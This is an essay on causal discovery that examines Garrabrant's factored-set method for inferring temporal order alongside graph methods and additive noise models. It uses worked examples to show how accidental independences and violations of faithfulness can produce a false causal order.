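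The same is true of the graph Y → X, which has its own three factors. Its probabilities must be P(Y=1) = 0.38, P(X=1 | Y=0) ≈ 0.097 and P(X=1 | Y=1) ≈ 0.632. The distribution is also faithful to this graph, and X and V are again independent only because the three numbers happen to satisfy an equation that the graph doesn't impose.

So genericity excludes both graphs in this form, not just the one with the arrow from Y to X. It leaves a mechanism in which a single random bit, V, decides whether Y copies X or reverses it. The two conditional probabilities then add up to 1 whatever the bias of V. X is inferred to come before Y because such a mechanism can lead from X to Y, but by Garrabrant's proof none with X and V orthogonal can lead from Y to X.

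The measure-zero result still holds when the assumption covers more variables, but each additional triple can add a surface that the true probabilities must avoid. Assuming faithfulness for X and Y does not commit someone to assuming it for X and V.

### The running example with a graph method

Given only X and Y, a graph method cannot settle the direction between them. Now add V to the list, and assume for the moment that there are no hidden common causes. The method proceeds as follows:

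1. X and V are independent, so no arrow connects them.
2. X and Y are dependent, and remain so given V. An arrow must connect them. The same is true of V and Y.
3. X and V become dependent given Y, since they are equal when Y = 0 and opposite when Y = 1. If Y were not a collider, X and V would be independent given Y, so both arrows must point into Y.

The resulting graph is X → Y ← V, and the distribution is faithful to it. A standard graph method therefore puts X before Y, as Garrabrant does. Both methods assume that the independence of X and V is not an accident.

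This may be surprising, because *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) calls xor probably the best-known example of a faithfulness violation. But xor alone does not cause the violation. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) describes a version in which Y is the xor of two fair coins, with some added noise. Any two of the three variables are then independent, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness would conclude that no arrows connect them. In the running example, neither bit is fair, and Y is dependent on each of them.

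The two methods lead to different conclusions when hidden causes are allowed. The graph method then shows only that Y is not a cause of X or of V, so a hidden common cause might still account for the dependence between X and Y. Garrabrant's proof allows for any hidden structure and still shows that every source of X is also a source of Y, because it uses the fact that Y and V together determine X. The steps above never use this fact. However, X can be before Y in Garrabrant's sense without causing Y, as when one hidden bit completely determines X and also affects Y.

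In other cases, the graph method infers more. Suppose Y is no longer the exact xor of X and V, and each combination of X and V instead gives its own probability that Y = 1. As long as the dependences remain, a graph analyst who rules out hidden common causes still finds X → Y ← V. Garrabrant's proof fails at its first step, because Y and V no longer determine X. Part of the randomness in X might not affect Y, in which case X would not be before Y. In the talk, Garrabrant concedes that Pearl's method can sometimes infer an order that his cannot. He attributes this to the extra assumptions that come with a list of variables.

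The analyst still has to think of putting V on the list because, as Garrabrant objects, graph methods cannot handle every definable variable at once. (Garrabrant limits this criticism to the early chapters of Pearl's *Causality* and to analysts without data from interventions.) Finding V is easy with two bits, since it is the only other variable that divides the four outcomes into two pairs, but with eight outcomes the analyst would have thousands of candidates.

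### Additive noise models

Another family of methods infers direction from two variables without anyone adding a third. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, extended earlier work on real-valued variables to discrete ones. An additive noise model from X to Y has the form

Y = f(X) + N,

where f is any function and the noise N is independent of X. If the data fit such a model from X to Y but not from Y to X, Peters and colleagues infer that X causes Y. They justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler explanation.

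An additive noise model can use addition that wraps around when its variables have finitely many values, as it does with the months of the year. With two values, this addition is xor, so the running example, Y = X xor V, is an additive noise model with f(X) = X and noise V.

To infer a direction, we also need to rule out a model X = g(Y) + N′ with N′ independent of Y. Only four functions map a bit to a bit. If g is constant, N′ is X or its opposite, and neither is independent of Y. If g leaves Y unchanged or reverses it, N′ is V or its opposite, which are also not independent of Y. No backward model exists, so the rule gives X as the cause. The calculation uses the same three independence checks that Garrabrant's analyst would make.

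The exceptions also coincide. For wrap-around addition, Peters and colleagues list three situations in which models exist in both directions:

- f is constant
- the noise is uniform
- X is uniform and f is a one-to-one function of a simple linear kind.

When Y = X xor V, f is not constant, so only the other two can occur, one when V is a fair coin and the other when X is. These cases are the two midlines of the square of product distributions, where the genericity assumption fails for the factored set with factors X and V. There, Peters's method allows both directions. Garrabrant's analyst also infers no order, because the database has no models.

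For variables with more than two values, Peters and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that uniform or constant variables and constant functions are the only exceptions. They do prove that if every value of X and of the noise has positive probability, a model that works in both directions must satisfy at least one extra equation. They regard such models as non-generic.

This result applies to data that come from an additive noise model. The inference also requires assuming that a process running from Y to X would not happen to look like an additive noise model from X to Y. In the running example, both this assumption and genericity exclude the graph Y → X with the probabilities 0.38, 0.097 and 0.632, because X and V would be independent only by accident.

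With more values, the two approaches can disagree. If f is one-to-one, Y and N together determine X, and Garrabrant's four-step proof still works with N in place of V. But suppose X is the month, Y is a temperature, and f depends only on the season. Then Y and N determine the season but not the month, so the proof shows only that the season is before the temperature. Whatever decides between June and July is in the history of X and might not be in the history of Y. Peters and colleagues would still infer that the month causes the temperature.

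Looking for a suitable f means searching derived variables of the form Y − f(X), of which there can be a great many. In one simulation, X had nine values and there were about 11 billion possible functions. Peters and colleagues start by matching each value of X with the value of Y that most often accompanies it. They then adjust one match at a time to make the noise as independent of X as possible. The procedure found the correct function every time after checking about a hundred functions.

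They also tested whether the method finds the right direction in finite samples. They generated 1,000 random models with wrap-around addition for each of three combinations of sizes, and drew 2,000 data points from each model. The method chose the correct direction in about 95% of cases and never chose the wrong one. In the rest, it made no choice, mostly because the independence test rejected the true model at about the rate expected from its 5% threshold.

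The method gave less clear results on real data. Peters and colleagues tested it on the sex and size of abalone, a kind of shellfish, assuming that sex affects size. With 1,000 animals, it found the expected direction for length, diameter and height, but with more of the 4,177 animals in the data set, it eventually rejected that direction too. For month and temperature in the German town of Furtwangen, it rejected both directions with 1,000 data points. In both cases, the evidence against the expected direction grew more slowly than the evidence against the reverse, so the researchers suggest preferring the expected direction. But that inference no longer relies on exact independence, which Garrabrant's database requires.

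Garrabrant claims in the talk that his approach can infer some very basic temporal facts that Pearl's cannot, and gives the two-bit case as an example. This is true if Pearl's approach means testing independences among the listed variables and the list contains only X and Y. But Peters and colleagues had published a causal discovery method twelve years earlier that covers this case, so the claim does not extend to causal discovery in general.

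Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge an earlier discovery method that tests functions of variables for independence, and they describe it as limited to two binary variables. Additive noise models, by contrast, allow any finite number of values, and *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) proves that, for real-valued variables, the joint distribution generically determines an entire causal graph. However, these models require noise that combines with the cause by addition. Factored sets apply to any function of any number of discrete variables and to conditional independences, and Garrabrant's three-bit example uses both.

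## Coincidences of probability that give a false order

In the talk, Garrabrant condenses his two-bit example into the rule that if X is independent of X xor Y, then X is before Y. Because the rule requires only a single statistical test instead of the database and the proof, it is easy to look for cases where it fails. In some of these cases a careful analyst can find a contradiction in the data, but in others the data contain no sign of the error.

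### When the rule applies

As before, V stands for X xor Y, so V = 1 means that the two bits differ. X and V are independent when V = 1 is equally likely for both values of X. In other words, Y must differ from X equally often whether X is 0 or 1:

P(Y=1 | X=0) = P(Y=0 | X=1)

Write p₀₁ for the probability of outcome 01, and so on. The condition then becomes

p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁) = p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁),

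and multiplying out leaves p₀₁ · p₁₁ = p₀₀ · p₁₀. The running example satisfies this, because 0.14 × 0.24 and 0.56 × 0.06 both equal 0.0336.

Suppose, for example, that X is whether a patient has an infection and Y is the result of a test for it, so that V = 1 means the test is wrong. The rule applies if the test is wrong at the same rate for infected and healthy patients. In the running example, it is wrong for 20% of each group.

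Most real tests don't have equal error rates. If a test misses 30% of infections and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, the infection is still before the result, but X and V are dependent, so the rule gives no order, which is harmless. The rule can give a false order when the equality holds for some reason other than the one Garrabrant's argument relies on.

The same algebra gives a condition for each pair of variables:

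| Independent pair | Condition | Order the rule gives |
|---|---|---|
| X and V | p₀₁ · p₁₁ = p₀₀ · p₁₀ | X and V before Y |
| Y and V | p₁₀ · p₁₁ = p₀₀ · p₀₁ | Y and V before X |
| X and Y | p₀₀ · p₁₁ = p₀₁ · p₁₀ | X and Y before V |

Nothing in the algebra prevents a distribution from satisfying two of these conditions at once.

### Height and age

In the online discussion of the talk, a commenter who writes as cousin_it pointed out that the first two conditions both hold whenever X and Y each have probability 1/2, even if X and Y are dependent. The commenter's example was to let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

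| | Younger half (Y = 0) | Older half (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter half (X = 0) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Taller half (X = 1) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

X and V are both 1 with probability 0.2, which equals 0.5 × 0.4, so they are independent. Y and V are independent by the same calculation. The rule then implies that being tall is strictly before being old and that being old is strictly before being tall. These can't both be true, because two histories can't each be a strict subset of the other.

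The taller half and the older half contain the same number of people, so there must be exactly as many tall young people as short old ones. If q is the probability of being both tall and old, then p₀₀ = p₁₁ = q and p₀₁ = p₁₀ = 1/2 − q, and both conditions hold for any q, however strong the correlation.

When all four outcomes are possible, only fair bits produce this particular contradiction. Dividing the condition for X and V by the one for Y and V gives p₀₁ / p₁₀ = p₁₀ / p₀₁, so p₀₁ = p₁₀. Then p₀₀ = p₁₁, so X and Y each take the values 0 and 1 with probability 1/2.

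It would be natural to dismiss 1/2 as an unlikely value for a probability, but here it follows from the definition of a median. The measure-zero result for factored sets fixes the structure and lets the probabilities vary. With a median, whoever defines the variable looks at the distribution first and puts the cut-off wherever it splits the population in half. If the population ages, the median age rises and the probability stays at 1/2. (A regulator such as a thermostat can also hold an equation in place while everything around it changes.)

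More detailed data don't remove the problem. If the analyst records height and age by quartile, there are sixteen outcomes instead of four, but the two median splits and their xor are still variables on those outcomes, with the same independences. The genericity assumption covers every variable on the outcomes, so almost any data set that sorts people into quartiles on two quantities contains this coincidence.

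### What the composition rule can detect

Garrabrant replied that probabilities of 1/2 are not in general position, and that his framework is not meant for them unless one has a specific reason to use them. He pointed to the uniform distribution on four outcomes, where all three conditions hold and the rule puts each of X, Y and V strictly before the other two.

This is the violation of composition described earlier. X is independent of Y and of V, but not of the pair (Y, V). The probability that X = 1, Y = 1 and V = 0 is 1/4, whereas independence from the pair would require 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The full database has no model, because listing both independences as orthogonalities would force X to be constant.

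Height and age fail in the same way, with V as the variable that would have to be orthogonal to the other two. The objection therefore applies to the short rule but not to the longer procedure, provided the analyst enters every independence and then checks that a model exists. An analyst who entered only the two assertions needed in the running example would still find a model and conclude that height comes first, without noticing a problem.

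The drawback of this protection is that if the full database has no model, the analyst can't infer the order of any variables in it, even those that have nothing to do with the accident. One pair of median splits is enough to leave the database without a model. The analyst could delete entries until a model exists, but would then have to decide which independences were accidental, and can't tell that from the table alone.

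Temporal inference also fails to recover some true orders. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, Y is the result received over a noisy line that flips 20% of bits at random, and V is whether the bit was flipped. X is strictly before Y, and X and V really are orthogonal. But because X is fair, Y is too, so Y and V are independent by accident and the full database has no model. Garrabrant suggested that a version of factored sets with added symmetries might handle such cases.

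When all four outcomes have positive probability, two of the three conditions hold together only if two of the variables X, Y and V are fair, and the database then has no model. If exactly one condition holds, the database always has a model, whose two factors are the independent pair. The check therefore detects coincidences that satisfy two equations but misses those that satisfy only one. Among all distributions on four outcomes, the ones it detects form lines and the ones it can miss form surfaces, so it misses the less extreme kind of coincidence.

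### A false order with no contradiction

The running example can arise from an accident of the kind the check misses. Swap the roles in the medical story, so that Y is the infection and X is the test result. Suppose that 38% of patients are infected, and that the test is positive for 63.16% of the infected patients and 9.68% of the others. These are the probabilities that the graph Y → X needs in order to reproduce the table:

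- Healthy patients who test positive make up 0.62 × 0.0968 = 0.06 of the total.
- Infected patients who test positive make up 0.38 × 0.6316 = 0.24.
- The remaining patients test negative. Of the total, 0.56 are healthy and 0.14 are infected.

This mechanism has three factors: whether the patient is infected, the result the test would give if the patient were healthy, and the result it would give if the patient were infected. The history of Y contains only the first factor and the history of X contains all three, so Y is strictly before X.

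Of the patients who test positive, 0.06 / 0.30 = 20% are healthy, and of those who test negative, 0.14 / 0.70 = 20% are infected. The result is therefore wrong 20% of the time whether it is positive or negative, so X is independent of V. The rule then puts the test result before the infection.

No check on the table can reveal this mistake, because the table has the same independences and dependences as the running example, and the factored set with factors X and V satisfies all of them. More data of the same kind would only confirm the probabilities. A doctor would reject the conclusion immediately, but only by knowing what infections and tests are, and the method is supposed to work without such knowledge. Within the inference, only the genericity assumption excludes the true mechanism.

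To see how special the numbers are, let r be the proportion of patients who are infected, s the probability that a healthy patient tests positive, and t the probability that an infected patient does. X and V are independent exactly when

(1 − r)² · s(1 − s) = r² · t(1 − t).

If s and t are both strictly between 0 and 1, exactly one value of r satisfies this equation. So every such test has one infection rate at which the rule gives the wrong order. For this test, that rate is 38%, and an epidemic that grows from 10% to 60% of patients must pass through it.

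The infection rate is very unlikely to be exactly 38% when a survey is taken, but a survey at a similar rate could still mislead. At an infection rate of 40%, 21.4% of negative results and 18.7% of positive results are wrong. In a sample of 1,000 patients, that difference is about the size of its standard error, so a standard significance test would usually fail to detect it. A second survey at a very different infection rate would show that X and V were no longer independent. If X and V really were generated separately, the error rate would stay at 20% for both values of X however common X = 1 became. An analyst with only one table can't make this comparison.

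Several other mechanisms produce the same table, and they don't all make the inferred order wrong:

| Mechanism | Free probabilities | Coincidence required | True order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws of X and V | 2 | none | X strictly before Y |
| X first, then Y with a separate error rate for each value of X | 3 | the two error rates are equal | X strictly before Y |
| Y first, then X with a separate error rate for each value of Y | 3 | the equation in r, s and t | Y strictly before X |
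| One roll of a weighted four-sided die | 3 | p₀₁ · p₁₁ = p₀₀ · p₁₀ | neither strictly before the other |

In the second row, the analyst reaches the right answer from the false premise that X and V are orthogonal. With the die, the analyst finds an order where there is none. The inferred order is the reverse of the true one only in the third row. So when genericity fails, the conclusion is no longer justified, but it may still be true.

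### Which coincidences are acceptable

Garrabrant's reply about probabilities of 1/2 didn't satisfy cousin_it, who then asked a more basic question about why an analyst should take one coincidence, the independence of X and V, as evidence of structure, yet assume that further coincidences don't happen. The method works as long as certain "conspiracies" among the probabilities don't occur, but it also relies on this independence, which would itself be a coincidence in an arbitrary distribution. Distributions on four outcomes have three free probabilities, and those in which X and V are independent form a two-dimensional surface in that three-dimensional space.

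The commenter put the question in terms of three bits, with restrictions added one at a time. Counting the free probabilities at each stage shows how much each restriction demands:

| Restriction on X, V and Y | Free probabilities left |
|---|---|
| none | 7 |
| X is independent of V | 6 |
| Y is also always equal to X xor V | 2 |
| X is also a fair coin | 1 |

Each line describes a set of distributions with zero volume in the set on the line above. Garrabrant's method gives no order on the first two lines, gives one on the third, and fails on the fourth. cousin_it wanted to know which real situations belong on the third line.

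Garrabrant answered that general position is always relative to a structure. The same table can be in general position for one structure but not for another. For example, the independence of X and V is exceptional if a single four-sided die determines both, but not if they are drawn separately.

This removes the apparent inconsistency, because the analyst assumes that some factored set explains every independence in the table and doesn't rank coincidences by how surprising they are. The running example satisfies this assumption, since the factored set with factors X and V explains its only non-trivial independence, but the uniform distribution violates it because no factored set explains all of its independences together.

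Mayer's later paper, *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), makes the role of the structure more explicit. Mayer starts with a possibly infinite family of independent random quantities and asks which other independences this family forces. An independence is structural if it holds in every distribution that keeps the family independent and gives probability zero to the same events. The family plays the part of the factors, and it must be given before one can ask which independences are structural.

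Mayer also points out that one can choose what to leave in general position. An earlier criterion, D-separation, extends d-separation to graphs in which some variables are functions of others. It leaves those functions in general position, so an independence that holds only for one particular function doesn't count as structural. In Mayer's theory, as in Garrabrant's, the functions are fixed and only the probabilities vary.

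That choice explains the large drop from six free probabilities to two. Garrabrant includes every variable that anyone could define on the outcomes, so once X and V are variables, X xor V is one too. The restriction on Y therefore holds by definition and requires no coincidence. It would seem remarkable to someone who received the three bits with no further information, because only xor and its opposite, among the sixteen functions from two bits to one, let you recover either input from the output and the other input. In the third line, only the independence of X and V is a claim about the world.

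Still, Garrabrant explains what the genericity assumption means but not when it is true. The reversed medical test is not in general position relative to any factored set that describes how its data arose, and the analyst has no way to know this from the table. Mayer's theorem can't help either, because it starts from a known family and derives the independences that family forces, while the family is what the analyst is trying to infer. Cousin_it's challenge about which real cases suit the method therefore remains unanswered.

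### Special maps and ordinary probabilities

In his paper, Garrabrant discusses how one might infer order without any independences. He considers a function chosen at random from a large factored set to a much smaller set of outcomes, and says there will probably be no orthogonality among the variables on those outcomes, apart from trivial cases. He doesn't calculate how unlikely an exception is, but with four outcomes one can count the exceptions.

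As in the earlier count of possible accidents, two non-constant variables on four outcomes can be orthogonal only if each has two values and each combination of values corresponds to exactly one outcome. The function from elements to outcomes must therefore compute one bit from some of the factors, compute another bit from different factors, and give each combination of the two bits its own outcome. For factors with two values each, the number of such functions is as follows:

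| Factors | Elements | All functions to four outcomes | Functions with an orthogonal pair | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 256 | 24 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 65,536 | 432 | 0.66% |
| 4 | 16 | 4,294,967,296 | 13,848 | 0.0003% |

With two factors, for example, the function has to send the four elements to four different outcomes, which it can do in 24 ways. The share falls quickly because a random function nearly always depends on every factor. With ten factors, the chance that a random two-valued variable ignores a given factor is 1 in 2⁵¹². If every variable depends on every factor, all the histories are the same, so no two are disjoint.

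If the function and the probabilities were both typical, an analyst would observe no independences and could infer no order. When an analyst observes an independence, at least one of the two must be atypical. Under the genericity assumption, the analyst always attributes the independence to the function.

There is a reasonable argument for treating coincidences in the function differently from coincidences in the probabilities. For factored sets of a given size, there are only finitely many functions to the outcomes, so each can have a positive chance of being the true one. Probabilities vary continuously, and under any smooth distribution over them, the chance of satisfying an exact equation that the structure doesn't force is zero. Even a very unlikely function that forces an exact independence is therefore a better explanation of it than an accident among the probabilities. This gives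 Garrabrant a better reply to cousin_it than the one about structure alone, because it explains why a coincidence in the function should be more credible.

But the argument depends on the independence being exact. An analyst can only find that two error rates agree to within some margin, and such agreement has a positive chance of occurring by accident. If the two rates were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they would agree to within one percentage point about 2% of the time. That is thousands of times the share of functions from four two-valued factors that give an orthogonal pair. By this rough estimate, if functions were chosen at random, most of the independences that analysts report would be approximate agreements that arose by chance.

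Random functions are also especially likely to produce near-accidents. Suppose there are twenty factors, each with two values of probability 0.3 and 0.7, and each of the roughly one million elements is sent to one of four outcomes at random. The probability of each outcome is then the sum of many small contributions and typically differs from 25% by only about 0.2 percentage points. The result is almost the uniform distribution, in which X, Y and V are pairwise independent. With 10,000 observations, an analyst would usually find no significant dependence between any two of them, although all three depend on all twenty factors. The composition check would at least give a warning here, because a database that lists all three pairs as orthogonal has no model.

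The inference is therefore only reasonable where functions that make variables depend on separate factors are much more common than random choice would make them. This is clearly the case in some settings. In the Game of Life, the states of two distant cells are orthogonal as long as the squares of initial cells that determine them don't overlap. Physical influence is often similarly local, and two people who toss coins in different rooms use different sources of randomness.

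This case is much harder to make for variables that summarise many influences, such as a patient's blood pressure or the price of a house. Two such variables probably share some factor in their histories, even if its effect is weak. If a sample shows no dependence between them, a small effect or an approximate cancellation is usually a more plausible explanation than disjoint histories, so an order that relies on their orthogonality has little support.

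## The measure-zero argument and its critics

A single probability table cannot show whether an independence is accidental, so any defence of the genericity assumption needs a premise about how the world produces probabilities. For any fixed structure, distributions with accidental independences have measure zero, and supporters of the standard defence conclude from this that accidents practically never happen.

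### From zero volume to zero probability

The argument has two premises:

1. For a fixed graph or factored set, the parameter values that produce an accidental independence have zero volume.
2. Nature draws the actual parameter values from a smooth distribution, which gives zero probability to every set of zero volume.

The measure-zero argument has two premises. The first is that the parameter values that produce an accidental independence form a set of measure zero. The second is that the actual parameters are drawn from a distribution that gives every measure-zero set probability zero. If both are true, an accidental independence has probability zero. The first premise is a theorem, but the second is a claim about the world that often goes unstated. Zhang and Spirtes state it in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012), where they call the argument perhaps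 the most powerful and most frequently used defence of faithfulness. The distribution doesn't have to be uniform, and the parameters can even be correlated, as long as no exact equation ties them together.

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares the argument to throwing an infinitely thin dart at a board with a line drawn on it. The line has no area, but the chance of hitting it still depends on how the dart is thrown. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, makes a similar point with the rational numbers. They have measure zero among the real numbers, yet we come across them constantly, because we don't draw numbers at random from the number line.

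For a factored set, the parameters are the probabilities of the factor values. In the running example, the second premise means that P(X=1) and P(V=1) are drawn as a random point in a square, which almost surely does not lie on the midlines. In the reversed medical test, the infection rate and the two test probabilities are drawn as a random point in a cube, which almost surely does not lie on the surface where X and V are independent.

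Like the earlier argument about functions to the outcomes, this argument requires that a structure be drawn first, with a positive chance for each candidate, and that the probabilities then be drawn from a smooth distribution.

Weinberger also asks what it could mean for a parameter to have a probability, since each parameter is a fixed number within one population. He proposes that a parameter "varies" when it depends on a further variable in a larger model. For example, P(V=1) might be 0.2 for one batch of medical tests and 0.3 for another, with the batch as the further variable. On this reading, the second premise is that no exact relationship holds among the variables behind different parameters. This is a claim about shared sources, much like the claims the analyst hoped to infer from the table.

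### Pearl's stability defence

Pearl calls a distribution stable if each of its independences would still hold under any other choice of parameters for the same graph. An independence holds under every choice of parameters exactly when the graph forces it, so stability is equivalent to faithfulness. Andersen treats stability as a stronger condition, but Weinberger disagrees, and Pearl's definition supports Weinberger. Because the two conditions are equivalent, the definition alone gives no reason to expect distributions to be stable.

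Pearl's reason is autonomy, the idea that each mechanism in a causal model can change without the others changing. In the earlier linear example, two effects cancelled because their strengths satisfied c = −ab. If the mechanisms are autonomous, the strengths "can and will vary independently when experimental conditions change", so Pearl expects such equations to hold only rarely.

Weinberger replies that autonomy makes a cancellation coincidental, not improbable. If two coins each independently land heads 90% of the time, both landing heads is a coincidence, but it happens 81% of the time. He thinks Pearl conflates the claim that failures of faithfulness are rare with the claim that they are eventually discovered. Autonomy supports the second claim, because a cancellation that holds under one set of conditions will disappear under another.

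The same is true of factored sets, which is why a second survey would expose the reversed medical test. But this defence requires data collected under several conditions, and Garrabrant's inference is supposed to work from one distribution.

Weinberger offers two other reasons to assume faithfulness when nobody knows how likely a cancellation is. First, a model that needs a coincidence leaves unexplained something that usually has an explanation. Second, a faithful model predicts the observed independences, whereas an unfaithful one accommodates them only through a choice of parameters. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had earlier objected to such reasoning because she saw no reason why a theory that implies the data from its structure alone should be more likely to be true than one that also needs particular parameter values. Weinberger accepts that his reasons don't directly show that the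 faithful model is more likely to be true. They would justify tentatively preferring the model with factors X and V to the one-factor model, but Garrabrant speaks of proving an order from probabilities, which requires more than a tentative preference.

### Near misses

Even if exact accidental independences never occur, an analyst with a finite sample can't tell an exact independence from a very weak dependence. Forré and Mooij (2023) explain in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* that a well-designed test gives the right answer if the sample keeps growing, but no fixed sample size is always enough, because a dependence can be arbitrarily weak.

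Zhang and Spirtes get a guarantee by assuming more than faithfulness. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting linearly for others. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if every partial correlation that the graph doesn't force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. With a fixed number of variables and n observations, λ has to be roughly 1/√n, so 10,000 observations correspond to λ = 0.01. This stronger assumption does exclude a positive volume of distributions.

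Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured that volume. They used linear equations with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and drew the strength of each arrow uniformly from −1 to 1. Their smallest example has the same form as the earlier one with cancelling effects, Y = aX + N₁ and Z = bY + cX + N₂. The three variables have six correlations and partial correlations, which are zero under the following conditions:

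| Variables | With no adjustment | Adjusted for the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | a = 0 | a = bc |
| X and Z | c = −ab | c = 0 |
| Y and Z | b(1 + a²) = −ac | b = 0 |

Each condition is a surface in the cube of possible values for a, b and c. The surfaces have no volume, but a finite sample cannot reliably distinguish points on a surface from points close to it, so each surface is in effect a layer with some volume. Larger graphs have more surfaces, which can also be more curved, so the layers fill more of the space.

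Uhler and colleagues then generated random graphs with up to ten variables, 10,000 for each combination of number of variables and average number of neighbours. With ten variables and an average of two neighbours each, the proportion of distributions that were not λ-strong-faithful was nearly 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 for λ = 0.001. Lowering λ from 0.01 to 0.001 requires about a hundred times as much data, and most of the distributions are still too close to a violation. The proportion that were not λ-strong-faithful grew with the number of variables and the number of arrows. According to *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024), later work on non-linear models and discovery with neural networks confirmed these results.

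For some shapes of graph, Uhler and colleagues also derived lower bounds of the form 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Shape | k | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 9 | 8.6% |
| ring | 46 | 37% |
| one source, eight intermediate variables, one common effect | 1,032 | over 99.99% |

One reply is that many near-violations of faithfulness are harmless because they come from weak arrows, and an analyst may not mind missing a very small effect. Uhler and colleagues tested this by excluding arrow strengths close to zero. The proportion of problematic distributions fell sharply for trees, but it barely changed for the third shape because strong effects along different paths can still nearly cancel.

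Another reply is that the uniform distribution of strengths is only an assumption. Uhler and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions would be lower if strengths in nature tended to be near −1 and 1, and higher if they tended to be near zero. They also note that the standard algorithm doesn't need every partial correlation to be large. When they counted only partial correlations between variables joined by an arrow, with a limited number of adjustments, the proportions fell slightly.

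Zhang and Spirtes point out that reducing λ may not make the excluded volume small if the parameters are unbounded. Factored sets avoid this problem because their parameters are the probabilities of factor values, which lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed factored set, the share of near misses therefore shrinks to zero as λ does.

The size of that share depends on the mechanism. If the infection rate and the two test probabilities in the reversed medical test are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, about 1.4% of the resulting mechanisms give a correlation between X and V of less than 0.01 in absolute value. In these cases, an analyst with 10,000 observations would usually treat X and V as independent and infer that the test result comes before the infection.

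The larger problem is that the genericity assumption covers every variable on the outcomes, so the analyst has to test them all. With four outcomes, only three pairs of two-valued variables could be independent, but with eight outcomes, 5,103 could be. Suppose there is only one factor, so that no two non-constant variables are orthogonal, and the outcome probabilities are drawn uniformly from all possible combinations. Then the average number of pairs with a correlation of less than 0.01 is about 0.06 for four outcomes and about 96 for eight. If the eight outcomes instead come from three independent bits, only 18 pairs of two-valued variables are orthogonal. Nearly independent pairs could therefore easily outnumber the independent pairs that the analyst is looking for.

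Stricter testing doesn't help. With thousands of tests, an analyst using the usual 5% threshold would find many dependences that aren't there. The analyst might avoid this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, but then, with 10,000 observations, would usually mistake any correlation below about 0.044 for independence. In the one-factor case with eight outcomes, an average of more than 400 pairs have correlations below that level.

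Checking that the database has a model offers some protection against spurious orthogonalities, because a database with dozens of them very probably has no model. To get an order, the analyst would have to decide in advance which variables deserve attention, and Garrabrant wanted to avoid relying on a chosen list of variables.

### Policymakers, organisms and selection

Near-violations of faithfulness are a problem even if the parameters come from a smooth distribution. Other critics deny that the distribution is smooth, because some processes push parameters towards values at which effects cancel.

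Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover raised this objection with policymakers in mind. Weinberger describes a version by Daniel Steel in which a city improves its roads. Drivers go faster, which would cause more deaths, so the city hires just enough police to keep the number of deaths unchanged. The road improvements affect deaths through both speed and policing, and the city has deliberately made the two effects cancel.

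Andersen argues that evolution does the same in organisms. Her example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water changes with the tides and seasons. Two ion pumps in their muscle cells together keep the internal ion balance steady, and the slugs can also seal themselves off from the water. The saltiness of the water affects the cells in several ways, yet the internal ion balance is independent of it over the range the slugs normally meet. Slugs with poorly matched mechanisms would have died, so those with well-matched mechanisms are heavily overrepresented among the slugs that biologists study.

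This doesn't by itself refute the second premise. If evolution only concentrates the parameters near the balanced values, their distribution can still be smooth, and exact balance then has probability zero. Andersen anticipates this point and argues that it makes no difference to a scientist who doesn't yet know the causal structure. The mismatch may be smaller than the measurement error. A system that recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds will also look perfectly balanced to an instrument that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds.

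Steel replies to Cartwright and Hoover that a policymaker who wants a cancellation can produce one only by steering the parameters, and only if nothing else disturbs them much. City governments rarely have such control, although evolved organisms may come closer.

Weinberger replies that these examples leave out a variable that standard methods require. If the city chooses the number of police by looking at how speeding affects deaths, whatever determines that effect also influences the number of police and, through it, speeding. That factor is therefore a common cause of speeding and deaths, and graph methods that assume there are no hidden common causes require it to be included. If the city's decision is also included, and some possible decisions don't produce a cancellation, road improvements and deaths are dependent overall and faithfulness holds. In the case of organisms, the omitted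 variable is survival, because a biologist who studies only living animals has selected the ones in which the effects balance.

Weinberger admits that real data sets often lack such variables. His reply is also less helpful to an analyst who uses factored sets. Garrabrant's models already allow any amount of hidden structure, so the method permits an omitted common cause. The analyst still reads the independence in the observed table as orthogonality, whatever a larger table would have shown.

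### A heater that hides the weather

A small example with a heater shows how regulation misleads each method. Let T = 1 if the night is freezing, H = 1 if the heater is on, and R = 1 if the room gets too cold. On mild nights the heater stays off, and the room gets too cold 20% of the time, perhaps because someone leaves a window open. On freezing nights the heater comes on half the time. The room then never gets too cold, but without the heater it does so 40% of the time. If 30% of nights are freezing, the probabilities are:

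| Night | Heater | Room | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mild | off | warm enough | 0.56 |
| mild | off | too cold | 0.14 |
| freezing | off | warm enough | 0.09 |
| freezing | off | too cold | 0.06 |
| freezing | on | warm enough | 0.15 |

On freezing nights, the chance that the room gets too cold is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, the same as on mild nights. T and R are therefore independent, although the weather affects the room both directly and through the heater.

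Under the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, the graph method finds that T and R are independent, so it draws no arrow between them. It connects H to both because H depends on each of them, even after adjusting for the other. T and R become dependent given H, since with the heater off the room gets too cold on 20% of mild nights and 40% of freezing ones. H must therefore be a collider, and the result is T → H ← R. The arrow from R to H reverses the true mechanism, in which the heater warms the room.

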